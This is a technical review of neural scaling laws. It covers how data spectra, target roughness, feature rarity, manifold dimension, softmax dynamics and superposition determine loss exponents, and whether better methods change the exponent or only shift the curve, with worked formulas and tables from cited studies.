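*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a simulation in which the delay is severe. Ramani and Jain trained models with up to 5,000 random features for 2,000 steps and steepened the input spectrum from b = 1.25 to b = 3, generating the target by the same recipe each time. With gradient descent, the exponent for model size fell from 0.30 to 0.01. When they solved for the best coefficients directly, which removes the difference in learning speed between directions, the exponent fell only from 0.35 to 0.20.

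By the rule above, 2,000 steps are enough to learn about 440 directions at b = 1.25 but only 13 at b = 3, so most of the features in the larger models did not have time to become useful. Ramani and Jain gave every model the same number of steps, whereas on a compute-optimal curve larger models train for longer, so their near-zero exponent overstates the effect on such a curve.

For cases in between, differentiating (a − 1)/(b + 1) shows that a small increase in b raises α if a increases by more than α times as much. At α = 0.15, for example, steepening the spectrum by 0.1 raises α only if a increases by more than 0.015. Because the required increase is small, the sign of the effect depends mostly on whether a increases at all when the spectrum steepens.

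### What real changes in the spectrum hold fixed

One of Bi and Calhoun's propositions is that any transformation of the data that steepens the spectrum improves the exponent. They suggest deduplication and "spectral purification" as practical ways to steepen it. The proposition assumes that the transformation leaves s unchanged, which may not be true.

If data have b = 1.2 and a = 1.5, multiplying the input in each direction k by k^(−0.4) multiplies its variance by k^(−0.8) and raises b to 2. The quantity to be predicted does not change, and the model can still express it with coefficients that are larger by a factor of k^0.4. Each direction contributes as much as before, so a stays at 1.5 and s falls from 0.21 to 0.125. The rescaling adds no information, and the data exponent of ridge regression remains 0.33. However, it slows learning in one-pass training, where the compute exponent falls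 from 0.23 to 0.17.

A steeper spectrum can raise the gain when the data itself changes. If a new collection of photographs has less fine detail, and each unit of detail matters as much to the answer as before, then less of the answer depends on fine detail. In that case a rises along with b, which is the situation the assumption a = b describes.

Cui and colleagues estimated b and s for three prediction tasks from the data and labels, without looking at the learning curves. They used kernels, which are formulas for the similarity of two examples and implicitly define the features of a linear model. The exponents these estimates predicted for ridge regression agreed well with the learning curves. The last two columns below apply the one-pass compute formula to the estimates.

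| Task | Kernel | b | s | a − 1 | α | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | Polynomial | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 11% |
| Odd or even handwritten digits | Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.097 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 8% |
| T-shirts or coats | Polynomial | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 10% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.046 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 5% |

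The two rows for handwritten digits use the same images and labels, so only the features differ. The Gaussian kernel has a much steeper spectrum, but its s is lower by a third, and a − 1 hardly changes. α would have risen from 0.16 to 0.19 if s had stayed at 0.15, and fallen to 0.14 if a had stayed the same. With the measured values, α is 0.12, so holding a fixed is the better approximation here, though it still slightly overestimates α for the steeper spectrum.

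This is only one pair of kernels, and Cui and colleagues note that their estimates vary somewhat with how they fit the power laws. But the whole table has the same pattern. From the flattest spectrum to the steepest, b more than doubles and s falls by more than two thirds.

Bordelon and colleagues made another measurement, using the features of an untrained image-recognition network on CIFAR-5M, a much larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. The task was to tell animate from inanimate objects. The spectrum was steep, with b = 2.0, but a − 1 was only 0.15, which makes s about 0.04. The predicted compute exponent is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the loss of the linearized network followed this prediction closely. Someone who knew only the spectrum and made the neutral assumption a = b would have predicted an exponent of 0.33, or a gain of 21% per doubling. The actual gain was 3.4%.

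Bi and Calhoun's experiments can't show which quantity stays fixed. They varied the spectrum of artificial data while keeping s at 0.5, and the learning curves became steeper as predicted. They acknowledge that they didn't test real datasets.

### How rough the target has to be

In the formula α = 2sb/(1 + b), the factor b/(1 + b) lies between one half and one for every b above 1. The compute exponent α therefore lies between s and 2s, however steep the spectrum is.

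A compute exponent α near 0.1 requires s between 0.05 and 0.1, whatever the spectrum. At α = 0.1, s is 0.083 for b = 1.5, 0.075 for b = 2 and 0.06 for b = 5. A data exponent of 0.1 in noisy ridge regression requires an even smaller s, at most 0.056. Targets with such small s are very rough, and their importance is spread thinly over an enormous number of directions. At b = 1.5 and α = 0.1, a − 1 is 0.25, so halving the reducible loss requires learning 16 times as many directions. The last of these takes 64 times as long to learn as the last direction needed before the halving, so compute grows by a factor of 16 × 64 = 1,024.

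If language models followed this theory, the Chinchilla fits would give both s and b, since the data exponent is 2s and the ratio of the model-size exponent to the data exponent is b. The published exponents, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, give s = 0.14 and b = 1.21. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give s = 0.18 and b = 0.95. This b is slightly below the range the theory allows, but the standard errors are large enough that b could be just above 1. Both fits imply a rough target and a fairly flat spectrum. Making the spectrum much steeper at fixed s could raise α to at most the data exponent, which is 0.28 in the published fit and 0.37 in the corrected one.

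### Predictive weight and rarity

In language, a pattern may be hard to learn because it is rare. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) models this case with text that contains separate features, ranked from common to rare. The feature of rank r occurs in a random example with probability proportional to r^(−ζ), and not knowing it adds an error proportional to r^(−β). In the model, a learner masters each feature the first time it sees it.

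After D independent examples, the learner has probably seen the features that it would expect to meet at least once, which are those up to a rank proportional to D^(1/ζ). The features beyond that rank leave an error proportional to

D^(−(β−1)/ζ).

This has the same form as the data exponent (a − 1)/b of one-pass training, with β in place of a and ζ in place of b. The two derivations have the same structure, although one involves weak signals and the other rare events.

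Zhao and Ren's version separates a feature's predictive weight from its rarity, which makes the two opposing effects easier to see. A larger β means that the features not yet seen matter less, and a larger ζ means that the learner needs more examples to see them. With a million examples, the learner reaches about rank 24,000 at ζ = 1.2, but only about rank 780 at ζ = 2. If β is 1.5 in both cases, the exponent drops from 0.42 to 0.25. But if each feature's weight is proportional to its frequency, then β = ζ and the exponent is (ζ − 1)/ζ, which rises with ζ.

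Assuming that seeing a feature once is enough to learn it is optimistic. Zhao and Ren point out that noise or correlated examples would require a richer theoretical model. Their result also covers only data, not the compute needed for a model large enough to store the features.

### Noise and easy targets

The formula (a − 1)/(b + 1) treats noise in the examples as negligible. In the theorem by Lin and colleagues for targets with a different from b, this holds only if a is at most b. When a is larger, a learner at full step size picks up so many directions that the noise it fits in them becomes the main source of error. The remedy is a smaller step size, which makes the learner stop at about D^(1/a) directions. The data exponent becomes (a − 1)/a, as in ridge regression, and the compute exponent becomes

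α = (a − 1)/(a + 1).

With noise, a steeper spectrum at fixed a doesn't change α until b reaches a, and lowers it after that. In the two examples, noise lowers the compute exponent at b = 1.2. With s fixed at 0.25 (so a = 1.6 when b = 1.2), the exponent starts at 0.23 instead of 0.27 and still rises to 0.33 at b = 2. With a fixed at 1.5, it starts at 0.20 instead of 0.23 and still falls to 0.17 at b = 2.

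Different rules apply to much easier targets. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) analyzed one-pass training on noiseless examples, using a model that sees random mixtures of the inputs. They found two sources of error that the simple derivation misses. The random mixtures spread a small part of the leading directions over many slow ones, and training on a few examples at a time adds its own noise. For b above 1, their results translate as follows.

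| Target | Compute exponent α | Effect of a steeper spectrum at fixed a |
|---|---|---|
| a below b + 1 | (a − 1)/(b + 1) | Lowers α |
| a between b + 1 and 2b | (a − 1)/a | None |
| a above 2b | 1 − 1/(2b) | Raises α |

As b increases, a single target can pass through all three rows. With a = 3, α rises from 0.58 at b = 1.2 to 0.67 at b = 1.5, stays there until b = 2, and then falls to 0.50 at b = 3. In the last row, training noise limits progress, and a steeper spectrum leaves fewer directions in which that noise can persist. Paquette and colleagues expect that a different algorithm could change the exponent there, since the limit comes from the training method. If s is fixed instead, a steeper spectrum raises α in every row.

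They also consider spectra with b below 1, for which the number of inputs has to stay in proportion to the number of parameters. For targets with a below b + 1 and not too close to it, the compute exponent is (a − 1)/2, so making the spectrum flatter than 1/k doesn't raise the exponent further at fixed a. The best allocation in this range increases parameters and training steps in equal proportion, as Chinchilla's does.

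The first row of the table is the one that matters for realistic targets. The boundary a = b + 1 corresponds to s = 0.5, while the values of s measured by Cui and colleagues, or implied by the Chinchilla fits, are all below 0.2. (Lin and colleagues' theorem also stops at a = b + 1, below the limit that Bordelon and colleagues gave.)

Measured exponents can converge slowly to these values. Paquette and colleagues measured 0.648 in one simulation where the theory gives 0.643, but in other cases the exponents were still changing at the largest models they could train in a day on one A100 GPU. They advise using models with more than 1,000 parameters if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is tolerable. For language models, an error of that size would be a third of the published Chinchilla exponent.

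When s exceeds 1, the error from ridge regression's penalty falls only as μ², no matter how smooth the target is. Statisticians call this limit saturation. Cui and colleagues therefore replace s with the smaller of s and 1 in their formulas, a restriction that Bi and Calhoun leave out. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) finds that ridge regression achieves the best possible rate up to s = 1, but that beyond this point the ratio of its error to the best possible error grows as a power of the sample size.

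### Mixtures of data

Training sets for language models combine web pages, books, code and other sources, each of which may have its own spectrum. Bi and Calhoun prove that the flattest component determines the spectrum exponent of a mixture, because it contributes most of the directions with small variances. With b = 1.3 and b = 2.5, the two values in their simulation, about 1,200 directions of the flat component have a variance above 0.0001, compared with 40 of the steep one. At still smaller variances, nearly all directions belong to the flat component. Its share of the mixture affects only where it begins to dominate. At a weight of 0.1%, its variances overtake those of the steep component at about the 300th direction.

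Bi and Calhoun conclude that the flattest component also determines the returns to scale, but this again depends on s being fixed. Suppose instead that the two components occupy separate directions and both have a = 1.5. After t steps of one-pass training, the error is about t^(−0.38) on the flat component and t^(−0.2) on the steep one. The error on the steep component falls more slowly, so it eventually accounts for most of the remaining loss.

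The compute exponent of this mixture is lower than that of either component. Training on the flat component alone would give α = 0.22, a gain of 14% per doubling of compute, and training on the steep one alone would give α = 0.14, a gain of 9%. The mixture has α = 0.11, a gain of about 8%, because the steep component determines how long training has to last, while the flat one determines how large the model has to be, since its many directions take up the model's capacity.

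## Whether real networks follow the spectrum of their data

The formulas that derive α from a spectrum describe linear models with fixed features. If they also hold for real networks, a developer could measure the data and estimate the gain per doubling of compute before training anything. Several studies support a looser version, in which the exponent depends on some property of the data, such as its dimension or how far correlations between words extend. A group of papers from 2025 and 2026 argues that language models have the same exponents on any ordinary text, and that the data changes only the constants that multiply the power law.

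### The dimension of the data

Suppose a camera photographs one object from every direction under a dimmable lamp. Each photograph may have a million pixels, but two viewing angles and the lamp's brightness determine all of them. The photographs therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the million-dimensional space of possible images.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides the data manifold into small regions and fits a simple function in each. With N regions on a d-dimensional manifold, each region is about N^(−1/d) wide. A network with ReLU units is roughly linear within a region, and a linear fit to a smooth function misses by an amount proportional to the square of the width. The squared error is proportional to the fourth power, so the reducible loss falls as

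N^(−4/d).

Excess cross-entropy has the same exponent as squared error, because it is quadratic in small errors. The model-size exponent α_N is then 0.4 for 10-dimensional data and 0.1 for 40-dimensional data. The argument also explains why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, or about a thousand times as many at d = 10, so a modest range of widths covers many orders of magnitude in model size.

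Testing this theory requires measuring d without using the loss. Sharma and Kaplan took the activations of a trained network's last hidden layer and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. On a d-dimensional manifold, a fraction 2^(−d) of the points have a second neighbor more than twice as far away as the first. That fraction is 25% in two dimensions and 0.1% in ten.

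They then trained student networks of many sizes to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 input features. The value of 4/α_N rose linearly with the number of features and almost exactly matched the measured dimension. The match failed for GPT-type language models, where Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but the measured dimension was at least 90. The theory still holds as an inequality, α_N ≥ 4/d, since a target with simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. But Kaplan's exponent came from a fit without a floor. Hoffmann's 0.34, from a fit with one, implies a dimension of only 12, which is so far below 90 that the inequality barely constrains the exponent.

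### Kernel spectra and changed inputs

A dataset's dimension and its spectrum are related. For one family of smooth covariances on a d-dimensional manifold, Zhao and Ren derive a spectrum exponent of b = 2q/d, where q measures the smoothness. For a given q, higher-dimensional data therefore has a flatter spectrum, and either property implies a lower loss exponent.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses this relation to connect the manifold argument to kernels. A very wide network trained with a small learning rate behaves like a linear model whose features stay fixed at initialization. If this model is trained to convergence, its loss falls with exponent b − 1 in both data and parameters, where b is the decay exponent of the features' spectrum. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the relation for random features of handwritten digit images, which they shrank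 to several resolutions to vary the spectrum.

Bahri and colleagues also tested ordinary image classifiers. Switching to another dataset or adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, while merging the classes into broader ones did not. Merging classes changes the target but leaves the images alone, so this suggests that the exponent comes from the inputs. It doesn't show which property of the inputs matters, because a new dataset differs in dimension, spectrum and labels. When the researchers plotted exponents against measured dimensions, the results for teacher-student networks followed the predicted line, but the researchers called the relationship for standard image datasets "less clear".

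### Predicting an exponent from CIFAR-100

A more direct test is to measure a spectrum, predict an exponent from it and train networks on the same data. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) did this with CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They fitted eigenvalues 10 to 500 of the pixel covariance and found b = 1.45.

Their prediction assumes that a network with N parameters captures the first N^ρ principal directions, which gives a model-size exponent of ρ(b − 1). A convolutional network's parameter count grows with the square of its width, and the number of directions it captures should grow in proportion to its width, so they expected ρ = 0.5 and an exponent of 0.225.

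One study used 90 networks with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, training each of 18 designs with five random seeds. The error rate fell with an exponent of 0.156 for a plain convolutional network and 0.106 for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Both are well below the prediction. The two families learned from the same images, but the first exponent is 47% larger than the second, so the spectrum of the pixels can't be the only thing that determines the exponent.

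Alnemari and colleagues reconcile theory and measurement by inferring ρ = 0.35 and ρ = 0.24 from the measured exponents. Because they fitted a separate ρ to each exponent, the formula would have matched any result. They leave a direct measurement of ρ to future work.

The measured exponents also have problems. They describe error rates, not losses, and come from fits without a floor. When the researchers fitted the training loss instead, they got exponents of 0.84 and 0.30. The exponent also isn't constant. MobileNetV2 had almost stopped improving at its largest size, where the local exponent was 0.006, as one would expect of large networks that see the same 50,000 images 200 times.

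### Skills in order of frequency

For language, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces principal directions with discrete skills, called quanta. A network learns the most frequently used skills first. If the k-th skill is used with frequency proportional to k^(−p), a model with room for n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−(p−1)). The exponent is p − 1 for model size and (p − 1)/p for data, the same as in one-pass regression with a = b = p.

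Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies follow a power law that agrees with the measured scaling exponent. However, they fitted that exponent without a floor, and when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor, the exponent nearly doubled. If the refit is right, the skills' frequencies match an exponent about half the true one.

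*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a model in which skills and manifolds coexist. Each theory is a limiting case of this model, and the smaller of the two exponents determines the scaling. If the skill exponent p − 1 were 0.34 and the manifold exponent 4/d, for example, the skills would determine the scaling for data with fewer than 12 dimensions, and the manifold would determine it for data with 12 or more. Networks in this model learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time.

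### Exponents from the statistics of text

The most precise prediction for language comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from the observation that a word depends on earlier words, but more weakly the further back they are. A learner with little text can't tell weak long-range dependence from chance, so more text lets it use a longer context. The theory needs two measurements:

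- The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit as n^(−h). This tells how much a longer context is worth.
- The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−c). This tells how hard a longer context is to exploit.

With D tokens of text, random fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out if n^(−c) is larger than that, which holds up to n = D^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, what remains is the value of the context beyond it, and the reducible loss falls as

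D^(−h/(2c)).

| Text | h | c | Predicted data exponent | Gain per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 12% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 9% |

On TinyStories, doubling the text lengthens the usable context by 48%, and doubling the context takes 3.4 times the text.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of each text, with enough parameters and compute that only the amount of data limited performance. The slopes agreed with the predictions within the error bars for 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and for all 8 on WikiText. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of text. When the researchers rescaled the curves by n^h and n^(2c), the curves coincided. This is a stricter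 test than comparing a single slope, since the curves would not coincide if h or c were wrong.

The researchers measured only one of the two inputs without using models. They counted correlations directly in the text, but there are too many possible contexts to measure entropies by counting, so they estimated h from the losses of their best-trained models. Several architectures gave nearly the same h, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so h seems to be a property of the text.

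The theory's reach is also limited so far, because the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, object that the analysis leaves out the irreducible loss. Including it would raise both h and the measured slopes, so theory and measurement might still agree, but the current values can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's data exponents of 0.28 to 0.37.

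### Features that change during training

Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect their formula to hold for kernels or shallow networks. The number of possible contexts rises rapidly with context length, so a learner with fixed features would need far more examples to make use of each additional word. They argue that deep networks avoid this requirement because they learn features of syntax and meaning as they train.

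The regression formulas are of limited use for ordinary networks, because the features change during training. In a kernel method or a very wide network, the features exist before training, so their spectrum is fixed and one can measure it in advance. That is why the measurements by Cui and by Bordelon predicted learning curves so well. In an ordinary network, every update to the early layers changes the inputs to the later ones, which changes the covariance matrix of those inputs and how the target lines up with its principal directions.

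These changes can raise α. If early training amplifies the weak directions without changing how much the target depends on each one, b falls while a stays the same. At a = 1.5, lowering b from 2 to 1.2 raises the gain per doubling from 11% to 15%. If the network also builds new features that each combine many weak directions, a would rise as well. Neither change would show up in the spectrum of the raw pixels or tokens.

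Some measurements suggest that the exponent depends on more than the data's spectrum. Sharma and Kaplan treat the manifold as dependent on both the data and the task, because a classifier can discard whatever doesn't affect the label, and they cite earlier work that found the lowest dimension in the last hidden layer. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the same educational web text with two ways of scaling the initial weights and learning rates. The standard scaling gave a model-size exponent of about 0.35, while one that keeps feature learning strong as networks widen gave about 0.5.

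The spectrum of the learned features is the one that matters, and it depends on the architecture and training as well as the data. Researchers can measure it only after at least part of the training, which makes it much less useful for forecasting.

### A fixed exponent from softmax

The argument for fixed exponents starts with softmax, which converts a language model's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities. Each probability is proportional to e raised to the logit, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely. To give one token a probability close to 1, the model must make its logit much larger than the others.

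Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, showed that this requirement alone can produce a power law. Let κ be the typical size of the logits, and suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly, so that only κ still has to grow. The argument has three steps:

1. The lead of the best token over the second-best is κ times a gap that varies from one context to the next. Contexts with a gap well above 1/κ add almost nothing to the loss. If near-ties are neither absent nor unusually common, the share of contexts with a gap below 1/κ is proportional to 1/κ, and so is the loss.
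2. Gradient descent increases κ at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/κ².
3. A quantity that grows at the rate 1/κ² grows as the cube root of time. The loss therefore falls as time^(−1/3).

Halving the loss means doubling κ, which takes eight times as long, where time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This sum is proportional to the number of tokens if the batch size and the schedule stay the same, so the data exponent is also 1/3. The argument does not rely on a power law in the data.

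The result holds only while κ is large but still far below its final value. In experiments with one-layer networks, the loss fell almost exponentially when the target probabilities were nearly equal, and approached the 1/3 law when the targets were sharply peaked. The slope stayed at 1/3 for inputs with a power-law structure, for networks with more layers, and for a classifier trained on handwritten digits.

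They then evaluated saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models. After subtracting a fitted constant for each model, they found that the loss fell with exponents close to 1/3 and that models of different sizes followed the same curve. The output logits didn't fit their account, because they stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. They attributed this to the weights continuing to change direction after they had stopped growing.

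The September 2026 follow-up by Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore shows that any softmax that has to produce a peaked distribution slows the whole model to the 1/3 law, wherever it sits in the model. Transformers use softmax in attention as well as at the output, to set how much weight each earlier token gets. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the logits of some attention heads kept growing as time^(1/3) late in training. To rule out the output layer as the cause, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's logits directly, without a softmax at the end. The output logits soon leveled off, but some attention logits kept growing, and the loss still followed the 1/3 law late in training.

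This experiment is good evidence for the mechanism in attention. It also means that the theory's explanation for the exponent has changed while the exponent itself has not. A prediction that applies to any softmax in a model is hard to refute by looking inside the model.

### Superposition and width

The corresponding argument for model size concerns width, the number of dimensions a model uses to represent each token. A model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens but a width of at most a few thousand, so it can't make every token's direction perpendicular to all the others. Storing more features than there are dimensions, by letting them overlap, is called superposition.

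Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then recover the features. They controlled how many features each network kept by using weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With strong weight decay, the network stored about m features without overlap and ignored the rest. The loss was then the total frequency of the ignored features. It followed a power law only if the frequencies did, in which case the exponent was p − 1, as in the skill theory.

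When they reversed the weight decay, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. Geometry sets a minimum for this interference. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, at least one pair has a squared overlap of

(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)),

or about 1/m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 vectors, the minimum is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. The loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

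The exception is when frequencies are very uneven, with p above 1.5, and the exponent for width depends on the data again. The measured exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(p − 1). The researchers found this rule by experiment and can explain each of the two values, but they haven't derived why the exponent switches from one to the other. Token frequencies in real text have p near 1, well inside the range where the exponent for width is 1.

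In four families of language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted loss exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla fits imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are about two standard errors below 1. This could mean that width is not the only limit on these models, or that they are not yet large enough for the simple law to hold.

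### The universality re-fit

Liu and Gore combine these results with a third, for depth. If successive layers do similar work and each reduces the error independently, their errors average out and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, which is an exponent of 1. If adding layers instead divided a smooth path into finer steps, the exponent would be 3, but measurements on trained models favor averaging. Together, the exponents of 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for data give the compute exponent of 1/6.

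They call this neural scaling universality, after the physics of phase transitions, where different materials share the same exponents. Data and architecture change the coefficients, which still matter a great deal. At α = 1/6, a coefficient 8% higher requires about 59% more compute to reach the same reducible loss. The coefficients they fitted for Chinchilla and Farseer differ by this 8%, although the two used different text.

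Their main fits hold the exponents at the theoretical values. The next table shows what they found when they let the exponents vary.

| | Width | Depth | Parameters | Data or training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pythia (four models) | | | | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

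The free exponents are close to the theoretical values, but Farseer's exponent for parameters is three standard errors below the prediction. Both the Chinchilla and the Farseer values imply a compute exponent of about 0.16, so halving the reducible loss would take roughly 75 times the compute, instead of the 64 times that the theory predicts.

Excluding some runs also improves the fit. Liu and Gore dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total, because the theory covers only well-trained models. They chose how many to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of the fitted constants. This is a reasonable way to find the region where a power law holds, but it leaves out the runs most likely to deviate from one.

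A compute exponent of 1/6 isn't enough to favor universality, because a spectrum with b = 1.4 also gives exactly 1/6 under the neutral assumption a = b, and image datasets have spectra near that. The separate exponents for parameters and data are more informative. At b = 1.4, regression predicts 0.40 for parameters and 0.29 for data, while the fits give about 0.30 and 0.35. The formula doesn't fit even without the neutral assumption, because the ratio of the parameter exponent to the data exponent should equal b, and for Farseer it is 0.86, below the range in which the formula applies. On these data, universality describes language models better than the simplest spectral theory does.

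Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory may be right at different stages of training, though they say this hypothesis is not fully verified. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, softmax is close to linear, and the exponent depends on the data. They note that Cagnetta's values agree with this early stage, and that the steeper 1/3 law takes over as the predictions concentrate on fewer tokens.

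### Power laws from random graphs

If power laws in the loss come only from power laws in the data, they should vanish when the data has none. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with random walks. They built a graph of 8,192 nodes with about 53,000 connections between random pairs, and generated sequences by stepping repeatedly from a node to one of its neighbors, chosen uniformly at random. The number of neighbors per node clusters around 13, correlations along a walk decay exponentially, and the graph's eigenvalues have a semicircular distribution, so the data contains no power law.

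Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still had power-law losses. An exponential curve fitted much worse, with a mean squared error 7 times as large when model size varied and 24 times as large when the amount of data did. The researchers then trained on increasingly complex data: text sampled from a table of English word pairs, text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally natural text. The last column below applies the standard formula for α to their average exponents.

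| Training data | Estimated entropy (nats) | Model-size exponent | Data exponent | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Word-pair table | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| One-layer transformer text | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Two-layer transformer text | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Natural text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.25 |

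The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. This is plausible from ordinary statistics. A program that counted how often each node follows each other node would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because the error of any average shrinks that way. Barkeshli and colleagues also tried a graph in which the number of neighbors does follow a power law. The results were similar, and the fit for model size was slightly worse.

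The experiment is consistent with the claim that the data sets the exponent. The model-size exponent for nearly the same small transformer was half as large on natural text as on word pairs. The exponents for random walks on random graphs are also far larger than any measured for large language models, so whatever produces the power law on random walks may not be what slows progress on text.

The same table counts against universality, which predicts an exponent of 1/3 for data where these models show about 0.5 or more. The data and models may partly explain the gap. The 1/3 law applies only when targets are peaked, and an entropy of 5.4 nats for word pairs means that many next words are plausible. Two-layer models that see only 50 tokens of context may also need sharply focused attention less. But if so, the law covers a narrower set of models than the word "universal" suggests.

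### Predictions for an altered spectrum

The theories make such similar predictions for existing language models that more fits to ordinary text will hardly distinguish them. Their predictions differ when someone deliberately changes the data, and the result depends on the change.

One could rescale the inputs to make the weak directions weaker without removing any information. Linear regression with gradient descent predicts a lower exponent α. The manifold theory predicts no change, since stretching a surface doesn't alter its dimension, and the skill theory and universality also predict no change. A network that learns its own features might undo the rescaling early in training.

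Another is to make rare features rarer, for example by generating text in which uncommon topics come up less often. The next table compares the skill theory with universality as the frequency exponent p rises.

| p | α, skill theory | Gain per doubling | α, universality | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 6% | 0.17 | 11% |
| 1.4 | 0.17 | 11% | 0.17 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 21% | 0.20 | 13% |

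The last row uses the superposition rule, which raises the width exponent from 1 to 2 at p = 2. Because the depth and data exponents stay the same, α rises only from 1/6 to 1/5. The two theories coincide at p = 1.4, so an experiment near that value would not distinguish between them.

In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the data exponent depends more on word order than on word frequency. If someone rewrote TinyStories so that correlations faded faster, with c = 1.2 instead of 0.88, and h stayed the same, the theory predicts that the exponent would fall from 0.185 to 0.135. Universality predicts no change as long as the next word stays about as predictable.

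Training repeatedly on the same data would be a simpler test. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the amount of distinct text limits how far back a model can usefully look, and more passes over the same text can't extend that limit. Liu and Gore regard training as limited by the number of steps, so they expect a model to keep improving on reused text if the text is varied enough.

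## Changing the exponent or only shifting the curve

The universality argument claims that every large language model has nearly the same compute exponent, α. If so, better methods and better data can only lower the constant K in L = E + K·C^(−α). If they can also raise α, their advantage grows with the size of the training run. Most measured improvements look like changes in K. The clearest exception is the move from recurrent networks to transformers, and a 2026 study of model depth may have found a smaller one.

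### A fixed multiplier and a growing one

Suppose a new method reaches every loss with m times less compute than the old one. Its curve is the old curve with C replaced by mC:

L = E + K·(mC)^(−α) = E + K·m^(−α)·C^(−α).

The exponent stays the same, and K is multiplied by m^(−α). On log-log axes, the line for the reducible loss shifts sideways without changing slope. The compute multiplier is m at every budget, so a method with m = 2 always has the same effect as doubling compute.

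Now suppose the new method follows E + K′·C^(−α′), with α′ larger than α. The old method needs some budget C_old to match it, and setting the two reducible losses equal gives

C_old/C = (K/K′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α − 1).

This multiplier grows with compute. If α′ is 10% larger than α, it grows as C^0.1, so a thousandfold increase in compute doubles it, whatever α is. A method that breaks even at 10^21 FLOP would be twice as efficient at 10^24 and four times as efficient at 10^27.

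| Increase in the exponent | Factor added by 10× compute | By 1,000× | By 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 4% | 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 39% | 2.5 | 15 | 220 |

A method with a better exponent can look worse than the baseline in a small test. Suppose that at 10^18 FLOP it only reaches the loss the baseline reaches with half the compute, and that its exponent is 10% higher. It then catches up with the baseline only at about 10^21 FLOP. A developer who tests ideas on small runs would probably reject it.

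Small differences in the exponent are hard to detect in a fit. A 1% increase from α = 0.154 is about 0.0015, while the standard error of α in the corrected Chinchilla fit is at least 0.007. Researchers therefore often train models with both methods at several sizes and check whether the multiplier rises with size. This comparison is more sensitive, but it depends on equally good tuning at every size.

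### Optimizers

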